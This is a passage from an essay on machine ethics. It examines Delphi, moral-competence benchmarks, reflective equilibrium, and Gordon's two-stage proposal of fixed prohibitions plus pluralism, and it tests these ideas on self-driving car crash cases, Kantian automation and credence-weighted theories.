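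On situations from the collection that were not in its training data, Delphi agreed with the workers 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, a general language model without this training, scored 60.2%. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds a score of 79.5% for GPT-4 and reports that GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples. Much of GPT-3's shortfall therefore probably came from having no examples of the sort of answer the workers gave, rather than from a lack of what Jiang and colleagues call moral sense.

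Delphi's failures include social biases, poor awareness of cultures outside the United States, and errors in judging illegal acts. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team's example that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light.

Some of Delphi's problems start with its data. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, found that much of the source text came from Reddit, especially a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Many of the judgements are not about morality. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and "you shouldn't" for a Mormon drinking coffee, which is a religious rule. The texts are also so short that they omit context that might change a person's mind.

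Jiang and colleagues defend their descriptive method on two grounds. First, machines have trouble applying abstract rules to real situations, where the rules often conflict. Lying to protect a loved one's feelings, for example, breaks a rule against lying but follows one against hurting people. Second, they argue that the method leaves less room for their own values, although they grant that complete neutrality may be impossible.

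Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's method to the political philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for common patterns in people's judgements about many cases. Rawls later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles of justice also correcting people's judgements, since a whole population may share a prejudice. Jiang and colleagues accept this and say that Delphi supplies only the bottom-up half.

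The first paper reports that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. The 2025 journal version is more careful. It describes the same figure as the share of predictions that match the workers' labels, and its abstract says that Delphi predicts the judgements of US participants. It also states that most of these participants were white and educated, and that releasing their judgements does not mean endorsing them.

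Talat and colleagues argue that no disclaimer can make such a system descriptive. Calling an act wrong means saying that people shouldn't do it, so a model that outputs moral judgements is normative whatever its makers intend. Talat and colleagues also argue that average opinion is a poor substitute for ethics, because moral views develop through debate and dissent, while a model fixes the views of one group at one time. Many reforms began as minority opinions that such a system would have labelled wrong.

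Better wording would do little to solve the first problem once another program acts on Delphi's output. Delphi could report that "most of these workers would call this wrong" instead of saying "it's wrong", but the program might act the same way in either case. Jiang and colleagues mention follow-up research that used Delphi to steer software agents in text-based stories towards social norms. In that role the workers' opinions decide what the agent does, so somebody needs to justify giving them that authority.

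### How researchers test language models' moral competence

Most tests of newer language models still use MoralDM's measure of success. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at a major AI conference in 2026, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. The number of such papers had been doubling about every 14 months.

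| What the evaluation does | Papers (of 69) |
| --- | --- |
| Asks for a verdict on a case | 68 |
| Compares verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asks the model for its reasons | 33 |
| Checks that verdicts are consistent | 28 |
| Tests whether the model weighs the relevant facts | 23 |
| Tests whether prompts can steer the model towards another moral outlook | 13 |
| Checks whether a verdict is reasonable, even if it differs from the reference | 10 |
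| Tests whether the model can tell that it needs more information | 3 |

The reference answers come from crowdworkers in some papers and from experts in others. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single answer to compare with. They would rather judge whether a model's verdicts are reasonable and consistent, how good its reasons are, and whether users can steer it appropriately.

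They also criticise what they call moral packaging. Nearly all the tests describe a situation in a few sentences, with the morally relevant details already picked out. They count only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find those details themselves. A hospital assistant would have to notice, among pages of routine notes, that a patient had never agreed to a procedure, and a high score on packaged dilemmas is weak evidence that it would.

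Reference answers are still useful because some cases are clear, and a model that gets them wrong has failed whatever moral theory one holds. The descriptive–normative objection applies to inferring "correct" from "most annotators said so", and that inference is much safer in clear cases than in contested ones.

### Principles from somewhere else

Kim and colleagues conclude that machines need principles that are supported by ethical theory, not derived from observing behaviour. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating racist and misogynistic remarks. They argue that choosing better people to learn from doesn't solve the problem, because most people have unconscious biases and studies have found that professional ethicists do too. Whoever selects the good examples also already needs a standard for telling good from bad. The bias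 found in ethicists also counts against MedEthEx, which learned from ethicists' verdicts.

In their own design, observation supplies none of the ethical principles. The machine has a set of action plans, each of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". Ethical principles turn each plan into a test proposition, and machine learning helps find out whether the proposition is true. For example, a delivery robot might plan to jump the queue whenever it is late. Under a principle of generalisation, the test might be whether the plan would still work if every late robot did the same. That is a factual question, which data can help to answer.

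Olson (2022), whose adviser Ken Forbus was one of MoralDM's creators, comes to a similar conclusion in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, arguing that a system that learns all its norms from data has true moral beliefs only if it happens to get good data. Olson proposes to test for this dependence on data by training a system on ordinary norms and then on the same norms with the verdicts reversed. Its beliefs about what to wear to a meeting should change, but it should still believe that hitting people with a bat is wrong.

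Olson admits that the basic principles also come from somebody, the engineers who put them in, and that this objection is serious. A system that passed the test would be hard to corrupt, but just as hard to correct if the engineers had chosen badly. Kim and colleagues likewise don't try to defend the particular principles they use. Their design therefore relies on moral philosophy to show that the principles are "independently justified", and philosophers disagree about the justification.

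### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, uses human judgements without treating them as final. A person compares considered judgements about cases with general principles and revises whichever seems less credible, until the two fit together. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues propose a computational version, in which researchers write both the principles and the judgements as algorithms, test the results, and revise them.

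Their main example is a program that matches kidney donors with patients. It follows a utilitarian principle of maximising the number of transplants, but several sets of matches may achieve the same maximum. Surveys can show which features people think should break the tie. Suppose the program ends up favouring patients in better general health, which seems reasonable, but someone checks the results and finds that this disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. The researchers then change the algorithm and look again at the principles behind it.

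The survey data here provide evidence about considerations that the principles missed. This use of the data doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", because people decide that disadvantaging the poor is unfair, and they could reject a popular tie-breaking rule for that reason.

Tae Wan Kim, the first author of *Taking Principles Seriously*, also co-wrote *Computational ethics* with Awad, both Andersons and others. *Taking Principles Seriously* holds that observed values cannot be the source of ethical principles, whereas *Computational ethics* holds that judgements about cases can lead people to revise a principle. The history of MedEthEx favours the second view. The Andersons moved on from their utilitarian program because of what the theory permits in certain cases, so judgements about cases overruled a principle. Philosophers regularly test theories this way, so it would be hard to find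 a principle that such judgements had not influenced.

If reflective equilibrium is a sound method, the objection defeats a system only when its builders treat human verdicts as final. That rules out MoralDM as a moral machine, because its only standard of correctness was agreement with the majority, though it may still be good psychology. It also rules out Delphi as a stand-alone adviser. Delphi could still provide evidence about common opinion, but its builders would need to survey a much wider range of people, and a worker's quick label on a short text is not obviously a considered judgement.

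The objection shows only that LIDA's design is incomplete, because its users could add principles that they are prepared to defend. They would also have to change how LIDA decides, or a strong impulse could still win out over a good rule when the timer runs out. Guarini's network and MedEthEx are in a better position, since both learned from verdicts that their builders had reason to think correct, not from a count of opinions. For them, the objection means that the machine's answers can be no better justified than those verdicts.

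## Disagreement among ethicists and Gordon's proposal

Builders who want more than a set of human verdicts to support a machine's answers will turn to moral theory, but ethicists disagree about which theory is right. Teaching programmers ethics can therefore correct their rookie mistakes without settling which theory they should install. On the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics blog, Segerdahl asks whether programmers may then pick whichever theory suits them, and whether we should allow both utilitarian and deontological cars on our streets.

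The latest PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, from 2020, shows how even the split is. According to its *Survey Results*, 1,741 respondents answered the question on normative ethics, and they could endorse more than one theory.

| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% |
| Deontology | 32% | 20% |
| Consequentialism | 31% | 21% |

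The remaining third did not settle on exactly one of the three. A programmer who installed the most popular theory would therefore be choosing one that nearly two thirds of these philosophers had not endorsed. They also disagree about whether morality rests on general principles. Of the 984 who answered that question, 55% leaned towards the view that it does and 34% towards particularism.

Builders of moral machines have chosen differently. Of the 50 entries that *Implementations in Machine Ethics* classifies by theory, 15 are deontological, 9 are consequentialist and 8 combine only those two. The total of 32 is slightly higher than Stenseke's count of 28. None of the 50 uses virtue ethics alone, although it is the most popular of the three theories among philosophers. The survey attributes this to rules being easier to program than character traits. Ease of programming is a poor reason to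 think a theory true, and Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, finds no consensus on which theory suits any particular domain.

Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Moral Robots*, name the lack of consensus among philosophers as the main problem with implementing an ethical theory. They consider two alternatives, legal principles and human-like moral competence. The law does not cover most everyday questions. It rarely forbids lying, for example, but people would be outraged by a household robot that lied to them all day. Human-like competence is open to the same objection as MoralDM, that people's actual judgements may be wrong.

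Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, argues that philosophers are well placed to help others choose which moral theory to believe, even if their own moral beliefs are no more reliable than anyone else's. This reasonably describes how an ethicist could help a programmer, but two programmers who had such help might still choose different theories.

### The two stages

As Segerdahl summarizes Gordon's proposal, rival ethical theories prohibit similar actions, so builders should give robots a binding list of immoral actions to avoid. Within those limits, the robots may use and balance several theories to solve moral problems "in a variety of ways".

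Neither the abstract of *Building Moral Robots* nor Segerdahl's summary names any action on the list, explains how much weight each theory should get, or specifies what the robot should do when the theories conflict. A machine's behavior would depend on these details, as a car crash can illustrate. The prohibitions in this example are invented, not Gordon's.

### A car that cannot stop in time

Suppose a self-driving car detects an obstacle too late to brake. Its list includes a ban on driving into people to spare property or avoid minor injuries.

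In one version, the obstacle is a parked van. Hitting it would wreck the car and bruise the passenger, and the only way round is over a crowded pavement. Segerdahl gives swerving onto the pavement as an example of something we may not want such cars to do. A utilitarian would reject it because the deaths far outweigh the damage, a deontologist because the pedestrians have a right not to die for the sake of a car, and a virtue ethicist because it would be callous. The ban rules out swerving, so the car hits the van without anyone having to decide which theory is right.

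In their Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Gordon and Nyholm raise a case in which the car must either hit five people on the road or swerve and hit one on the kerb. The ban doesn't apply, because lives are at stake either way. A utilitarian would have the car swerve, while a deontologist might have it stay on course, on the grounds that killing someone who was in no danger is worse than failing to save five others.

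Philosophers know this choice as the trolley problem. In the PhilPapers survey, 63% of respondents would switch a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one, and 13% would not. But only 22% would push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, while 56% would not, which means that many of those who would switch do not decide by the number of lives alone. The car's list does not cover this choice, so the decision passes to the second stage.

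In the last version, the six people stay where they are, but a broader rule, "never kill a human being", replaces the ban. Now the list forbids both options, even though the car will still hit somebody. Leben, in *Ethics for Robots*, points out that a rule against harm fails in this way when every option, including doing nothing, harms someone.

One remedy, which Nallur describes from work on autonomous aircraft, is a planner that selects a plan violating no ethical concerns or, if that is impossible, the plan violating the fewest. For the car, the result depends on what counts as one violation. If the planner counts broken rules, the two options tie, since each breaks the same rule. If it counts deaths, the car swerves, and the designers have adopted the utilitarian answer without saying so.

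Leben favours maximin, a principle he derives from Rawls, which selects the option whose worst-off person does best. Maximin alone can't decide between the options if somebody is certain to die either way, but it can if the person on the kerb would probably survive the impact and the people on the road would not.

The last two versions describe the same crash but use different lists of prohibitions. A narrow list leaves most of the hard crashes to the second stage. A builder who wants a broad list also needs a rule for when to break a prohibition, because broad prohibitions can rule out every option.

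### Whether prohibitions favour deontology

Absolute prohibitions are typical of deontology. Act utilitarians, who judge each act by its own results, think that any kind of act could be right if the alternatives were bad enough. A machine that will never do certain things, whatever the consequences, therefore seems to have the normative bias that Gordon wants to avoid.

Gordon could reply that utilitarians have their own reasons to accept such a list. Rule utilitarians want people to follow whichever rules produce the most well-being overall, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* notes that a machine built on this theory could look very much like a deontological one. Even an act utilitarian may want fixed rules for a machine that is bad at predicting consequences. If a car wrongly concludes once in a thousand times that driving onto a crowded pavement would save lives, a flat ban on doing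 so could easily do more good than letting the car calculate.

The camps would then support the same list for different reasons. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Gordon and Nyholm report that the philosopher Iason Gabriel has suggested looking for such a consensus on principles for AI, though they ask how likely those principles are to find wide support.

The reply works for narrow prohibitions, where exceptions would almost never do any good, but not for a ban on ever swerving towards a bystander. A utilitarian would expect that ban to lead to more deaths in foreseeable situations, and most of the philosophers who would divert the trolley would presumably object too. Gordon's list can avoid bias only by leaving such bans out, which makes it shorter and leaves more decisions to the second stage.

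### Agreement on easy cases

This raises the worry that the theories agree only on cases where nobody needs guidance. According to Allen (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, utilitarians and Kantians agree about clear wrongs but dispute what counts as harm and when harm is acceptable. Everyone could accept the rule "Do not cause unjustified harm", but each side would interpret it differently.

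The evidence of agreement among ethical guidelines for AI has the same weakness. Gordon and Nyholm cite a review in which 60 of 84 sets of guidelines featured non-maleficence, but the reviewers used that heading for security, safety, precaution and bodily integrity, among other things, so the agreement is partly just a shared label.

Philosophers agree more on some particular verdicts than on moral theories. Among those who answered the relevant PhilPapers questions, 75% thought capital punishment impermissible and 82% thought abortion permissible in the first trimester, but no moral theory had the support of more than 37%. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the questions about verdicts offered two main answers and the one about theories offered three. Still, it suggests that people can share a conclusion without sharing a theory. *Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical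 Research*, a survey of 824 bioethicists in the United States, also found areas of consensus on practical questions about health research.

Other everyday questions divide philosophers almost as much as the theories do. On eating animals, 48% thought it permissible to eat meat, 26% accepted only other animal products, and 18% rejected both. A kitchen robot that roasts a chicken does something that more than four in ten of these philosophers consider wrong in ordinary circumstances. A list of only what all the theories condemn would permit the robot to cook the chicken, but it wouldn't be neutral, because a vegetarian would say that it omits a serious wrong.

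Gordon's best defence is that easy cases make up most of a machine's work. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* argues that runaway trolleys are extremely rare and that experts and the public largely agree on what counts as decent behaviour in many domains. A delivery robot that reliably avoided knocking people over, blocking wheelchairs and filming through windows would be better than one that didn't, even if it could never resolve a moral dilemma.

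Gordon's list would also help programmers. Nallur distinguishes rules, which typically specify what a machine may do in a given context, from constraints, which specify what must not happen. If a system satisfies a constraint, its designers can be mathematically certain that it will never reach the forbidden state. This approach suits Gordon's list well, but only where sensors can recognise the forbidden state, so engineers may not know how to implement a prohibition even when ethical theories agree on it. Sensors can easily measure the distance to a pedestrian, for example. But Nallur points out that no known system can apply the military principle of proportionality, which requires assessing whether an attack would do too much harm for what it achieves.

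### Several theories and one decision

The second stage is less developed than the first. If a vehicle must either hit five people on the road or swerve and hit one on the kerb, utilitarianism favours swerving and one kind of deontology favours staying on course, so telling the vehicle to use both theories does not yet settle what it should do.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* describes how builders have dealt with this. In some hybrid systems one theory dominates, and the machine applies another only when the first gives no verdict, for example because two rules conflict. The builder then has to justify putting that theory first. In others no theory dominates, and the survey raises the question of how such systems should combine conflicting results. MoralDM, whose mixture of theories Gordon and Nyholm admire, switches between them by a fixed rule, but anyone who rejects its idea of sacred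 values will also reject the rule.

HERA, a project Nallur also covers, represents several ethical principles as logical formulas and checks whether each permits a given action. Its designers can therefore compare philosophical approaches and see where they conflict, but this doesn't settle which principle to follow. People also have to supply the model of what causes what, and the machine can't revise it when circumstances change.

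Gordon could answer that pluralism does not guarantee a unique solution to every moral problem. Where informed people disagree after careful thought, more than one option may be defensible, and a machine that picks any defensible option has done nothing clearly wrong. Similarly, two good doctors may advise the same patient differently, and nobody concludes that one of them is immoral.

That seems right for a single decision. It is less satisfying for a manufacturer, because software that runs in a million cars will make the same choice in every similar crash. If the programmers let the cars stay on course, the five die each time, and their families may reasonably ask why the company chose that policy. The company can answer that both options were defensible, which explains why the policy was not outrageous but not why it was chosen.

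The Andersons advise leaving the decision to a human where there is no consensus. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* replies that declining to act is also a moral choice, and that keeping machines that face such decisions out of use gives up their benefits, such as the potential of autonomous cars to prevent accidents. In a crash there is no time to ask a human, so the design team would have to balance the theories in advance. The method would then be pluralistic only in the sense that the team considered several theories before it chose.

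### Committing to one theory openly

A builder could instead choose a single theory and say which one. Singh (2022) did this in *Automated Kantian Ethics* with Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

Singh writes each principle, or maxim, as a triple (*C*, *A*, *G*), meaning "in circumstances *C*, do act *A* for goal *G*." To will a maxim is to do *A* whenever *C* holds. The program checks whether the maxim would still achieve its goal if everyone willed it. If not, the act is prohibited. For example, someone short of cash might falsely promise to repay a loan in order to get easy money. If everyone in that position did so, lenders would stop lending and the plan would fail.

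The system runs in Isabelle, software that constructs and checks logical proofs, on top of an existing logic of obligation. Given a definition of lying and the assumption that nobody believes a statement if everyone lies about it, Isabelle proves that lying is prohibited. Joking is permissible in the system, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. Isabelle can also list the facts each proof used, so a critic can see which assumption to attack.

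Singh argues only that Kant's theory is the most natural one to automate, not that it is the best. Gordon would call the result a normative bias, but anyone can see it, unlike the bias in a pluralistic machine whose designers never wrote down how they balanced the theories.

Choosing one theory doesn't remove the hard cases either. Singh introduces the subject with a car that must either kill three pedestrians or swerve into a tree and kill its passenger, but demonstrates the system on jokes and on lying to a murderer. The test gives no clear answer in the car case. The maxim "when I cannot stop, swerve into a tree to save the pedestrians" seems to pass, since pedestrians would still survive such encounters if every car followed it, but so does "when I cannot stop, stay on course to save my passenger".

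Describing the goal differently might change this. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who considers a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. If all mothers did this, she could not count on being alive to sleep, since her own mother might have killed her. Similarly, passengers who want to be safe in general could not count on safety if cars ran over pedestrians, because passengers also walk. Pedestrians would face the same problem if cars sacrificed their passengers. Singh acknowledges that formulating a maxim and deciding which circumstances are morally relevant is difficult, and that the system does not solve this problem. For example, someone who wants to lie for money can get the maxim past the test by restricting it to people called John Doe.

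### Weighting theories by credence

Another approach is to treat the choice of theory like any other uncertain question. The philosopher William MacAskill has defended methods of this kind for people who don't know which moral theory is true, and Kyle Bogosian has proposed using moral uncertainty in machine design. In the simplest version, each theory gets a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. The machine multiplies each theory's score for an action by that credence, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total.

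Suppose a car has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological theory. Swerving from five people towards one saves a net four lives, so it scores +4 under utilitarianism compared with staying on course. It scores −*x* under the deontological theory because it kills a bystander. The credence-weighted total is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4*x*, or 2.4 − 0.4*x*, so the car swerves if *x* is less than 6 and stays on course if *x* is more than 6.

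Given the numbers, this method always produces a decision, but nobody knows how to measure *x*. Deontologists don't normally express the wrongness of killing in units of lives saved. A vote weighted by credence wouldn't need a common scale, and here swerving would win by 0.6 to 0.4. But a vote ignores how much is at stake according to each theory.

It is also unclear where the credences should come from. A builder could use the PhilPapers percentages, but that would treat a theory's popularity as its probability of being true. Expert opinion may be some evidence about ethics, but it is still opinion, and a builder who relies on it would have part of the problem Delphi had with its crowdworkers.

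Absolute prohibitions cause a further difficulty. If no benefit could ever justify killing a bystander under a given theory, *x* is infinite, and even a 1% credence in that theory outweighs everything else. Gordon's two stages could help if the machine first removed the options that are wrong under every theory, then applied credences to the rest, with a limit on how much any one theory can count. This would give his second stage the procedure it needs. The designers would have to publish the numbers and the limit, or at least know them, but the machine would still not be neutral because people could dispute both.

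### Fixed prohibitions in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude language models has a similar outline to Gordon's proposal, with a few fixed prohibitions and broad judgement for everything else. The resemblance is not evidence that Gordon influenced it, because law and the professions have long combined a few firm rules with judgement.

The combination is easier to apply to a language model than to a car. A model can normally decline a forbidden request, so prohibitions will seldom leave it without a permitted option. Declining may still let someone down, and a model that operates equipment could, like the car, face situations where stopping also does harm.
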